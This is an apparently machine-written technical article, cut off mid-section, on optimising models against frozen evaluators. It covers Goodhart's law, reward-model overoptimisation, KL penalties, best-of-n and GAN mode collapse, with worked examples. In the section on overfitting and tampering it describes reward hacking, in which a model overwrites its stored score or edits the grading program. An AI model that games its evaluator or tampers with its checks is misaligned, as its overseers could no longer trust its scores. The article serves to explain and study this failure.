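# Optimising a model against a frozen evaluator

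## Targets, evaluators and what it means to freeze one

Machine-learning developers often train one model to score highly with another. The scoring model may be a classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images, or a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. It approximates a judgment that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a face is convincing or an answer is helpful, and it works far faster than people could. But if the scoring model stays fixed while the other model trains against it, the other model can learn to produce outputs that score very well but that nobody wanted.

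The target is what the designers want from the outputs, whether or not anything measures it. The evaluator is the function that scores outputs during training; papers also call it a critic, a judge or a proxy. The optimiser is the procedure that raises the score, either by changing the model's weights or by choosing among its outputs. It has access only to the evaluator, so it raises the score even when doing so moves the outputs further from the target.

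A frozen evaluator is one whose parameters do not change while a model is optimised against it. A network with fixed weights still has gradients with respect to its input, so a training program can compute which small changes to an image would raise the score and adjust the image generator accordingly. Because the evaluator does not learn, if it overrates some kind of output at the start of training, it will still do so at the end.

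The most obvious reason to freeze an evaluator is cost, because keeping it up to date takes fresh labels, usually from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that estimating human preference accurately takes many labels, and even more when the differences are small. They avoided the expense by using a large model in place of human judges to generate 100,000 comparisons.

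Freezing the evaluator also makes training more stable. When the evaluator changes during training, an output that earned a high reward earlier may now earn a low one, and the optimiser has to undo its earlier changes to the model. A fixed score also allows comparison between early and late outputs, or between two training runs. This matters because many learned scores have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues, for example, had to shift each evaluator's scores so that the untrained model averaged zero before they could compare the evaluators.

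### Goodhart's law

The trouble with optimising a stand-in is much older than neural networks. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once people start to use it as a means of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, was writing about the audit of British universities. (Strathern's "target" is the number people try to raise, so it corresponds to the evaluator and not to what the designers want.)

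The law describes an outcome and leaves the cause open. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four causes, which often occur together:

- Regressional: the score equals the target plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the relationship between score and target, observed on ordinary outputs, no longer holds.
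- Causal: the optimiser intervenes on the system, and the intervention itself breaks the link between score and target.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, acts in a way that breaks the link. In the story usually told here, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of the four cases. In the extremal case, longer answers were always better in the evaluator's training data, so it may reward length without limit, well past the point where more words help. In the causal case, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so padding an answer adds length without the information.

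Regressional error can lead to bad choices even when the noise is zero on average. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a numerical example. Five actions are each worth $10, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth minus $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, but whoever picks the action with the highest estimate will probably pick a bad one, because only the very noisy estimates can reach very high values. The error in the highest estimate grows with the number of options searched.

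How much harm noise does depends on its shape. Write $X$ for the target and $Z$ for an independent error, with both normally distributed and the score equal to $X+Z$. Gao and colleagues give the expected target at a given score $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If target and error vary equally, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in the target. The expected target still rises with the score, however far the optimiser goes. Noise of this kind makes the target improve less than the score does, so if the target falls, there must be another cause.

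Heavier-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are rare but not vanishingly so, are one candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution. With a bounded target and errors that follow a power law, the average target rises at first and then drops sharply as selection tightens. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that, even when score and target correlate at 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the target. A trained network's errors have more structure than that, so the figure is best taken as a warning that a score can correlate highly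 with the target overall and still be unreliable at the extremes.

### Discriminators and GAN classifiers

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks in which the evaluator never stays still for long. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and returns its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the image is real. The two pull a single objective in opposite directions:

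$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image from the training data. The first term is high when the discriminator accepts real images, and the second is high when it rejects generated ones. Training alternates between the two networks. A discriminator step adjusts the discriminator's weights to separate a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones. A generator step then adjusts the generator's weights so that the current discriminator rates the generated images as more real. In practice, developers often have the generator minimise $-\log D(G(z))$ instead, which pushes in the same direction and gives a stronger signal early in training, when the discriminator rejects nearly every generated image.

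*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, describes the discriminator as a "moving, adaptive" measure of the gap between real and generated samples. If a certain texture raises the generator's score, it soon appears in many generated images and few real ones, and the next updates train the discriminator to treat it as evidence that an image is fake. Without those updates, the generator could keep using the texture, and the optimum it then tends towards can be calculated exactly.

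A GAN classifier, like a discriminator, distinguishes generated images from real ones, but researchers train it afterwards, as a separate network, on real images and images from generators that have already finished training. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"* (Pathak and Dufour, 2023) uses "discriminator" for the network that learns alongside a generator and "classifier" for the one trained later. It defines an artifact as any property that distinguishes a generated image from a real one, whether or not a person can see it. GAN classifiers work because the discriminators left some artifacts uncorrected. Their success also makes them natural frozen evaluators, and Pathak and Dufour trained new generators to fool them.

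### Reward models, KL divergence and best-of-n

For language models the usual evaluator is a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. People find it hard to give an answer 7.3 out of 10 consistently and much easier to say which of two answers is better, so developers collect comparisons. They then assume that the chance of preferring one response over another depends on the difference between two hidden rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write this standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, as

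$$\Pr(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R_i - R_j)/\beta)}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the rewards and $\beta$ sets how noisy the judgements are. With $\beta = 1$, equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of three gives 95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until the comparisons that people actually made become as probable as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. This is why such scores have no natural zero.

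The reward model can then drive reinforcement learning, in which the language model (the policy, in the vocabulary of that field) produces responses and an algorithm shifts its weights towards the ones that score well. Developers commonly limit how far the policy may move from where it started. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{z} \pi(z) \log \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}$$

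Here $\pi_0(z)$ is the probability of response $z$ before optimisation and $\pi(z)$ the probability after it. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy favours responses that used to be rare. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a policy gave one response 2 per cent of the time before optimisation and always gives it afterwards, the divergence is $\log 50$, or about 3.9 nats.

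Developers can subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, or cap the divergence. Aouad and colleagues let the policy maximise reward within a cap of $K$ nats, and use $K$ to measure optimisation pressure. The measure is rough, because a policy can also change in ways that don't affect the reward, and different algorithms produce different divergences for the same gain in reward.

Best-of-n is a simpler optimiser that leaves the weights alone. It draws $n$ responses from the policy, scores each and keeps the highest. Its divergence from the original policy follows from $n$ alone, and Gao and colleagues use the formula

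$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The distance grows only logarithmically with the number of responses. Choosing the best of 1,000 gives a distance of about 6 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

With either method, the score can keep improving after the target has stopped improving. Optimising past that point is called overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues define it more strictly, as the regime in which a higher score means a lower true reward.

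### An example with three outputs

The economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. He imagines a model that can give only three outputs to some prompt. Before optimisation, it gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. The outputs' true acceptabilities, which are the target, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

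The evaluator's score gives 60 per cent weight to acceptability and 40 per cent to a spurious feature. The three outputs rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on the spurious feature, and their overall scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output therefore scores highest, by 0.02.

This evaluator looks good on the model's ordinary outputs. It correctly ranks the first output above the second, and those two make up 98 per cent of what the model produces. Across all three outputs, weighted by frequency, the correlation between score and acceptability is about 0.88.

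An optimiser now raises the average score, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nat of divergence. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$ and rescales them to add up to one. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Gans gives the start and end of the process, and the rows between them follow from the formula.

| Penalty λ | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average score | Average acceptability | KL divergence (nats) |
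|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

At first the optimiser moves probability from the second output to the first, as its designers hoped, and average acceptability rises from 0.743 to about 0.86. By then the second output has almost no probability left, and the only way left to raise the score is to move probability from the first output to the third. This raises the score only slightly, from 0.619 to 0.640, while average acceptability falls by more than half. The score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady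 progress.

Best-of-n also raises acceptability at first and then lowers it. Keeping the best of four draws gives an average acceptability of 0.84. From 19 draws onwards the average is worse than with no selection, and with 100 draws it is 0.47, because 100 draws will usually include the rare third output.

Gans chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and the result depends on a small difference in score. Had the third output scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, maximising the score would have led to the first output, with an acceptability of 0.9. The evaluator would still have been badly wrong about the third output, but that output would no longer have ranked first. An evaluator's average accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether it is safe to optimise against. That depends on whether some bad output scores above the good ones and whether the optimiser can reach it.

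### Overfitting and tampering

A model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Gao and colleagues suggest treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy and general performance as the goal. The usual test is to try the model on fresh examples and see whether the score drops.

That test can miss overoptimisation entirely. A policy that has learned to exploit a reward model may keep earning high rewards on new prompts, because the reward model makes the same mistake there. In Gans's example, the optimiser has exact values for every probability and score, so there is no sample to overfit, yet acceptability still falls. Detecting the problem requires a person or a held-out evaluator, meaning one that the model was not trained against. Overfitting may still have contributed earlier, if the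 evaluator's errors came from learning from too few comparisons.

Tampering is a separate problem. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes students' grades, which alters the measure but not the learning, and they class this as causal Goodhart. A trained model would do the equivalent by overwriting the stored score or editing the grading program. No tampering occurs in the three-output example, where the evaluator runs exactly as built and gives the third output 0.64. People use "reward hacking" for both tampering and cases like the three-output example, but the two need largely different remedies. Access controls can keep a model away from the grading program, but they can't correct an evaluator that gives its highest score to the wrong output without being tampered with.

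## What a generator does when its discriminator stops learning

We can work out where a generator ends up when it trains against a frozen discriminator by using a case with three possible outputs. Suppose the real data contain these outputs in proportions 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the generator currently produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. It produces the second output too often and the third too rarely.

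### Why the optimum is a single output

Write $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for the probability of output $x$ in the real data and $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ for its probability under the generator. The GAN objective, which the generator minimises, is then

$$V = \sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + \sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

The generator does not affect the first sum. In the second, once $D$ is fixed, each output $x$ has a fixed loss, $\log(1-D(x))$, and the sum is the average loss over the generator's outputs. It is therefore linear in $p_{\text{gen}}$, as *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) notes. The average cannot be lower than the lowest loss, and equals it only if all the probability is on the output with that loss, which is the one with the highest $D$. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) states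 that for any fixed discriminator, the optimal generator is a delta function, a distribution with all its mass at the $x$ that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Using $-\log D(G(z))$ instead changes the losses but not their order, so the optimum stays the same.

If several outputs tie for the highest rating, any mixture of them scores the same as any one alone, so the objective does not favour keeping a mixture. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves the same result for language models rewarded for correct answers, and points out that an optimum at a corner of the space of distributions puts all the probability on one response, even when other responses are also correct.

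Suppose the discriminator in the three-output case had finished learning against the current generator before it was frozen. It then rates the three outputs 0.55, 0.33 and 0.67, by a formula derived below. The table gives the objective for three possible generators, first with that discriminator frozen and then with a new discriminator fitted to each generator. Lower is better for the generator.

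| Generator | Probabilities | Discriminator frozen | Discriminator refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Exact match to the data | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −1.44 | −1.39 |
| Third output only | 0, 0, 1 | −1.76 | −0.54 |

A generator that produces only the third output does better against the frozen discriminator than one that reproduces the data exactly, but it does worst of the three generators against a refitted one.

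*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), the paper that introduced the method, shows that when the discriminator is refitted optimally to each generator, the objective equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generator's distribution and the real data. This divergence is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence and is zero only when the two distributions match. Plotted against $p_{\text{gen}}$, the objective is a bowl with its lowest point at the real data. Freezing the discriminator replaces the bowl with its tangent plane at the current generator. Near that point the plane slopes the right way, so a few generator updates help. Further along, the bowl curves back up, but the plane keeps going down until it reaches a corner, where the generator puts all its probability on a single output. If the discriminator freezes at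 the bottom of the bowl, where it rates everything 0.5, the plane is level and the generator gets no signal, so nothing would bring it back if it drifted.

Goodfellow and colleagues warned in the original paper that the generator must not train too much without discriminator updates, or it will map too many values of the random input $z$ to the same output $x$. They called this "the Helvetica scenario". The usual name now is mode collapse, where a mode is one of the distinct clusters in the data.

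In practice, a generator converges on the discriminator's single highest-rated output slowly, if at all. Gradient descent moves each sample in a direction that raises its rating, so samples that start in different places may reach different local maxima. A network trained for a limited time against a frozen discriminator can therefore end up producing a handful of outputs.

### The gradient term that ordinary training leaves out

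A discriminator that is still learning will respond to whatever the generator does, and the generator's gradient could take the response into account. Write $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ for the weights of the two networks and $f$ for the objective. If the discriminator's weights depend on the generator's, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{df}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D}\,\frac{d\theta_D}{d\theta_G}$$

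The direct term, $\partial f/\partial\theta_G$, gives the change in the loss if the discriminator stays fixed. The response term, $(\partial f/\partial\theta_D)(d\theta_D/d\theta_G)$, gives the change in the loss because the discriminator changes in response to the generator. Ordinary GAN training uses only the direct term, so every generator update treats the discriminator as frozen. Metz and colleagues describe each of these updates as a partial collapse towards a single point. The next discriminator update normally limits the damage by lowering the rating of that point. If the discriminator is permanently frozen, $d\theta_D/d\theta_G$ is zero, so the direct term is the whole gradient and the collapse can run to completion.

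Their remedy, the unrolled GAN, restores the response term. Before each generator update, it simulates $K$ further discriminator updates, computes the generator's loss against the resulting discriminator, and backpropagates through all $K$ steps. The real discriminator then takes one ordinary step. With $K=0$ this is a standard GAN. Giving the discriminator $K$ real updates before each generator update is different, because the generator would train against a better discriminator but its gradient would still include only the direct term. The difference disappears once the discriminator is optimal, since $\partial f/\partial\theta_D$ is then zero.

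On a toy dataset of eight clusters arranged in a circle, Metz and colleagues' standard GAN moved from cluster to cluster, covering only one at a time. With ten simulated discriminator updates, it covered all eight. They also built a dataset with 1,000 modes by stacking three handwritten digits, one per colour channel. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the standard GAN produced about 31 modes and the ten-step version about 327. With a discriminator half the generator's size, they produced 628 and 817. Unrolling added more modes with the smaller discriminator, but still left about two thirds uncovered.

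These gains could come from the simulated updates alone, which give the generator a better discriminator to train against, rather than from the response term. Metz and colleagues tested this by switching the term off on the eight-cluster problem. At first this made no difference, probably because the discriminator was already close to its optimum at every step. When they made the discriminator lag by updating the generator five times for each discriminator update, training needed five simulated steps with the response term and ten without it. So the term seems to matter mainly when the discriminator is behind.

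### The Dirac-GAN

The smallest GAN that shows the effect has one parameter on each side. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, call it the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, $D(x)=\psi x$. In their convention a higher $D$ means "more likely generated", the reverse of the convention above, so the generator tries to make $\psi\theta$ small. Its loss is $-\log(1+e^{-\psi\theta})$ plus a constant, and a gradient step of size $h$ gives

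$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{h\,\psi}{1+e^{\psi\theta}}$$

The generator starts at $\theta=0.5$, with $\psi$ frozen at 1 and $h=1$. The discriminator correctly rates the generated point as more fake than the real data, scoring it 0.5 against 0. The first step subtracts $1/(1+e^{0.5})=0.38$ and brings $\theta$ to 0.12, much closer to the data. The second takes it past them to −0.35. The discriminator's score is a straight line that keeps falling on the far side, so −0.35 rates as more real than the data, and −0.93, where the third step lands, as more real still. The steps grow towards a length of 1, and $\theta$ never returns to the data.

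If the discriminator learns too, its matching step is $\psi \leftarrow \psi + h\theta/(1+e^{\psi\theta})$. Once $\theta$ becomes negative, $\psi$ begins to fall, and when $\psi$ changes sign it pushes the generator back. The table compares $\theta$ under a frozen discriminator, one that takes a step after every generator step, and one that also has a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\psi^2$ on its slope.

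| Generator updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.93 | −1.65 | −3.41 | −5.37 | −7.36 |
| Updated | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.37 | −0.85 | −1.00 | −0.63 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Updated, slope penalised | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Continuing to update the discriminator keeps the generator near the data but does not by itself make it settle there. With infinitely small steps, the two players' contributions to the rate of change of $\theta^2+\psi^2$ cancel exactly, so the pair circles the solution for ever. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the orbit spirals outwards if both players take finite steps at the same moment, and found stable cycles when they take turns. The generator doesn't settle because, even when it is exactly on the data, nothing pushes the discriminator's slope to zero, and the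 remaining slope moves the generator away again. Penalising the slope pushes it to zero, and adding noise to the samples has a similar effect. Two popular variants based on the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, don't converge on this example if the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates per generator step.

By the same reasoning, a frozen discriminator with any nonzero slope, however slight, eventually drives the generator arbitrarily far from the data. A slope of zero avoids this but gives the generator no information about where the data are. Switching to the non-saturating loss only slows the drift, and $\theta$ still falls through 0.50, −0.12, −0.59, −0.95, −1.23 and keeps falling without limit.

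Pixel values are bounded, so an image generator facing a frozen network could not move in one direction for ever and would stop at some maximum of the ratings. The cycling also depends on the data being concentrated at a point or on a thin surface within a larger space, which Mescheder and colleagues consider realistic for photographs.

The proof that slope penalties work covers only generators already near the solution, and later experiments have qualified it. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on the 1,000-mode digit dataset. Training diverged early when they penalised the slope only at real images. Penalising it at both real and generated images kept training stable, but with the classic loss the generator still covered only 693 modes. To cover all 1,000, they also had to change the loss to one that rates each generated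 image relative to a real one. Stability and variety are thus partly separate problems for a GAN, even when the discriminator never stops learning.

### The density ratio inside an optimal discriminator

The collapse in the three-output case is not due to a lack of information in the discriminator. To see what a fully trained discriminator contains, hold the generator fixed and choose $D(x)$ separately for each $x$ so as to maximise

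$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_{\text{gen}}(x)/(1-D(x))$, and therefore

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}, \qquad \frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The expression on the right is the density ratio, which is how many times as common an output is in the data as in the generator's samples. For the three outputs, it is 1.2, 0.5 and 2. Multiplying each ratio by the generator's probability for that output gives the output's exact probability in the data.

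*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) uses the ratio to correct the output of a finished generator without training it further. The method draws a sample, divides its ratio by the largest ratio that occurs, and keeps the sample with the resulting probability. In the three-output case the largest ratio is 2, so the method keeps the outputs with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 1. Out of 100 draws, it keeps on average 30 of the first output, 10 of the second and 10 of the third, which matches the data's proportions but discards half the samples.

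Other uses of the same ratios give the wrong distribution. Discarding every sample with a ratio below 1 would remove the second output altogether, although it makes up a fifth of the real data. Best-of-n with ten draws, scored by the ratio, would give the third output 65 per cent of the time instead of 20. A ratio of 2 means that the third output should appear twice as often as it does now, but a generator trained to maximise the ratio would produce nothing else.

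With real networks the correction is only approximate. Azadi and colleagues explain that nobody can compute the optimal discriminator exactly, and that the acceptance rate becomes tiny in a high-dimensional space. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 98.9 per cent of their samples had less than a one in 10,000 chance of being kept, so they added a constant that raises the acceptance rates but makes the correction inexact. On a toy problem with 25 clusters, their method still raised the share of samples close to a cluster from 70 to 90 per cent, with no loss of clusters. On ImageNet, it lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a closer match, from 14.8 to under 14. *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (2021) describes later methods that use the same ratio in other sampling schemes.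 These methods let the user choose the acceptance rate but sample from an approximation to the data.

The frozen discriminator is still useful here because the generator is also fixed. The ratio compares the data with one particular generator. Once that generator changes, the old ratio overstates the shortage of whatever the generator now produces more often.

### How a KL penalty turns maximising into reweighting

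Training can respect the ratio too, if it includes a KL penalty. Let $r(x)$ be the evaluator's score, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the model before optimisation and $\beta$ the penalty per nat of KL divergence (written $\lambda$ in Gans's example). The model maximises

$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The best $p$ is the one already used in Gans's example:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

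where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why it is the best, solve it for $r(x)$ and substitute the result into $J$:

$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $p$. It is zero when $p=p^*$ and negative otherwise, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In their reading, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the weight of evidence for each output, and training approximates the posterior.

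If the score is the logarithm of the density ratio, $r(x)=\log(p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x))$, then with $\beta=1$ the exponential undoes the logarithm, $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancels, and the optimum is $p_{\text{data}}$. Other values of $\beta$ raise the ratio to the power $1/\beta$ before it is multiplied by $p_{\text{ref}}$. The table's values come from the formula, with the three-output generator as the reference.

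| β | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average score | KL divergence from the data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

The average score rises from top to bottom, while the match to the data improves until $\beta=1$ and then gets worse. The right penalty is 1 only because the score is a log ratio on its natural scale. If the evaluator doubled every score, the right penalty would be 2. A reward model's scores are not guaranteed to be on this scale, so developers have to find a workable $\beta$ by trial.

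*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every output a non-zero probability, provided the reference does. It concludes that the generator cannot collapse, but a non-zero probability can be very small. At $\beta=0.1$ the second output keeps a probability of about four in a million, which in practice is a collapse.

If the score is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, a very small $\beta$ should preserve the reference model's variety among valid answers, because they all score the same. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real training tends to collapse here too, because the network cannot represent the ideal distribution. When $\beta$ is small, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the reference, so a network that repeats a few safe answers does better on the training objective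 than a varied one that sometimes errs. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

### Collapse and exploited error are separate failures

The evaluator in the table above scores each output with the exact log ratio, yet strong optimisation still leaves only one of the three outputs. Korbak and colleagues argue that the same would happen to a language model if it simply maximised a reward that captured human preferences perfectly over all possible texts. It would write only the highest-scoring text. They cite losses of fluency and variety in models tuned for translation, summarisation and dialogue, but most such models also had imperfect rewards, so we can't tell from those cases whether the maximisation or the flawed reward was responsible. The algebra shows that maximisation alone can eliminate variety.

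*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to the objective, and says that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that an outcome is rewarded less as it becomes more common. The model then tends to produce outcomes in proportion to their original rewards.

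Whether collapse counts as a failure depends on what the generator is meant to produce. It is a failure in an image generator that should reproduce the variety of real faces, but users of a translation system may want only one good translation per sentence. Korbak and colleagues partly accept this exception, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

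Exploited error, unlike collapse, requires an evaluator that ranks a bad output above the good ones, as in Gans's example. With a correct ranking, strong optimisation there would still have concentrated on one output, but it would have been the most acceptable one. The two failures also need different repairs. A well-chosen KL penalty can eliminate collapse completely when the score is an accurate log ratio, but when the score is wrong, the same formula reproduces the error in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$. A more accurate evaluator, in turn, does not prevent collapse if the optimiser simply maximises its score. In a GAN with a frozen discriminator, the two failures usually occur together, because the output with the highest rating is likely to be overrated.

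### Why a discriminator misjudges outputs it was not trained on

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for $D^*$ shows why such errors should be expected. Where neither the data nor the generator has any probability, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and they note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there. A real network still outputs a number for images in that region, even though no training example has ever corrected it there.

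The generated half of a discriminator's training data keeps changing. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) point out that at each step the discriminator learns only from real data and the current generator's output. Neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. To measure it, Liang and colleagues saved sets of 70,000 generated digits at intervals during a GAN's training, then trained a fresh discriminator to convergence on each set in turn. Its ability to recognise each set fell steeply after it moved on to the next. They note that ordinary GAN training does not run each stage to convergence, so the experiment is better evidence that forgetting can happen than of how much occurs in a typical run.

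Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, examined a discriminator during training on the eight-cluster dataset. The further a point lay from the current generated samples, the higher the discriminator scored it, whether or not any real data were there. At step 3,500, the discriminator classified points that the generator had produced at step 3,000 as real. They add that if the discriminator were fixed at that point, nearly all the generated points would move in the same direction and training would diverge, much as in the Dirac-GAN. They found similar behaviour in simple networks trained on handwritten digits and in convolutional ones trained on small photographs of objects. A convolutional discriminator trained on celebrity faces did better. Many real faces were local peaks of its scores, so it could pull nearby samples towards recognisable faces.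 How badly a discriminator judges unfamiliar images therefore depends on the network and the data.

Metz and colleagues came closest to testing a frozen discriminator directly. They trained a generator against a group of five past discriminators and varied how long each stayed in the group before a newer one replaced it. Training became less stable as this delay grew, and with long delays the generator's output left the plotted region. They hypothesise that each discriminator is accurate only in regions where it was trained, that holding it fixed gives the generator time to exploit other regions, and that the newer discriminators then overcorrect.

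The same weakness can bring back old artifacts. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) describes a network that refines computer-rendered images to look real, and warns that it can reintroduce artifacts that its discriminator has forgotten. The paper addresses this by storing earlier refined images and drawing half of each batch of generated examples from them. This protects against artifacts the network has produced before, but does little about images that no earlier version produced, and long training against a fixed evaluator is likely to produce such images.

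## Image generators trained to fool fixed GAN classifiers

The simplest way to train a generator against a frozen GAN classifier uses one generator, one classifier and one round of training. In *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020), Chai, Bau and colleagues started with a fully trained generator of celebrity faces and a classifier that identified its images with 100 per cent accuracy. They froze the classifier and continued training the generator against both the classifier and the generator's usual discriminator, which kept learning. The faces looked much the same afterwards, but the classifier's accuracy fell below 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

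Part of this fall probably came from scores crossing the cut-off between "real" and "generated". Average precision, which depends only on how well the classifier ranks generated images against real ones, fell less. Chai and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the altered generator's images, and it recovered the lost accuracy. Because their classifiers judge an image patch by patch, researchers can see which parts mark it as generated. The second classifier relied less on the background and more on the face. The generator had apparently learned to hide the artifacts in plain backgrounds but not those in hair and other detailed textures. This evidence comes from classifiers, not human judges.

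Chai and colleagues also found that a detector can reach high accuracy by learning something irrelevant. They trained a standard network on one generator's faces and tested it on six other sets of images. When they processed real and generated images identically, its average precision ranged from 47 to 79 per cent. When they saved the real images in one file format and the generated ones in another, it scored 100 per cent on all six, because it was detecting the format. Training a generator to fool that detector would have done little to reward better faces.

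### How each round works

Pathak and Dufour repeated the exercise over several rounds with pools of generators, to find out whether independently trained generators share artifacts and what happens to those artifacts when training penalises them. In each round, they first trained a pool of generators on the same real images, each from different random starting weights. They then froze those generators and trained new classifiers to tell the generated images from real ones.

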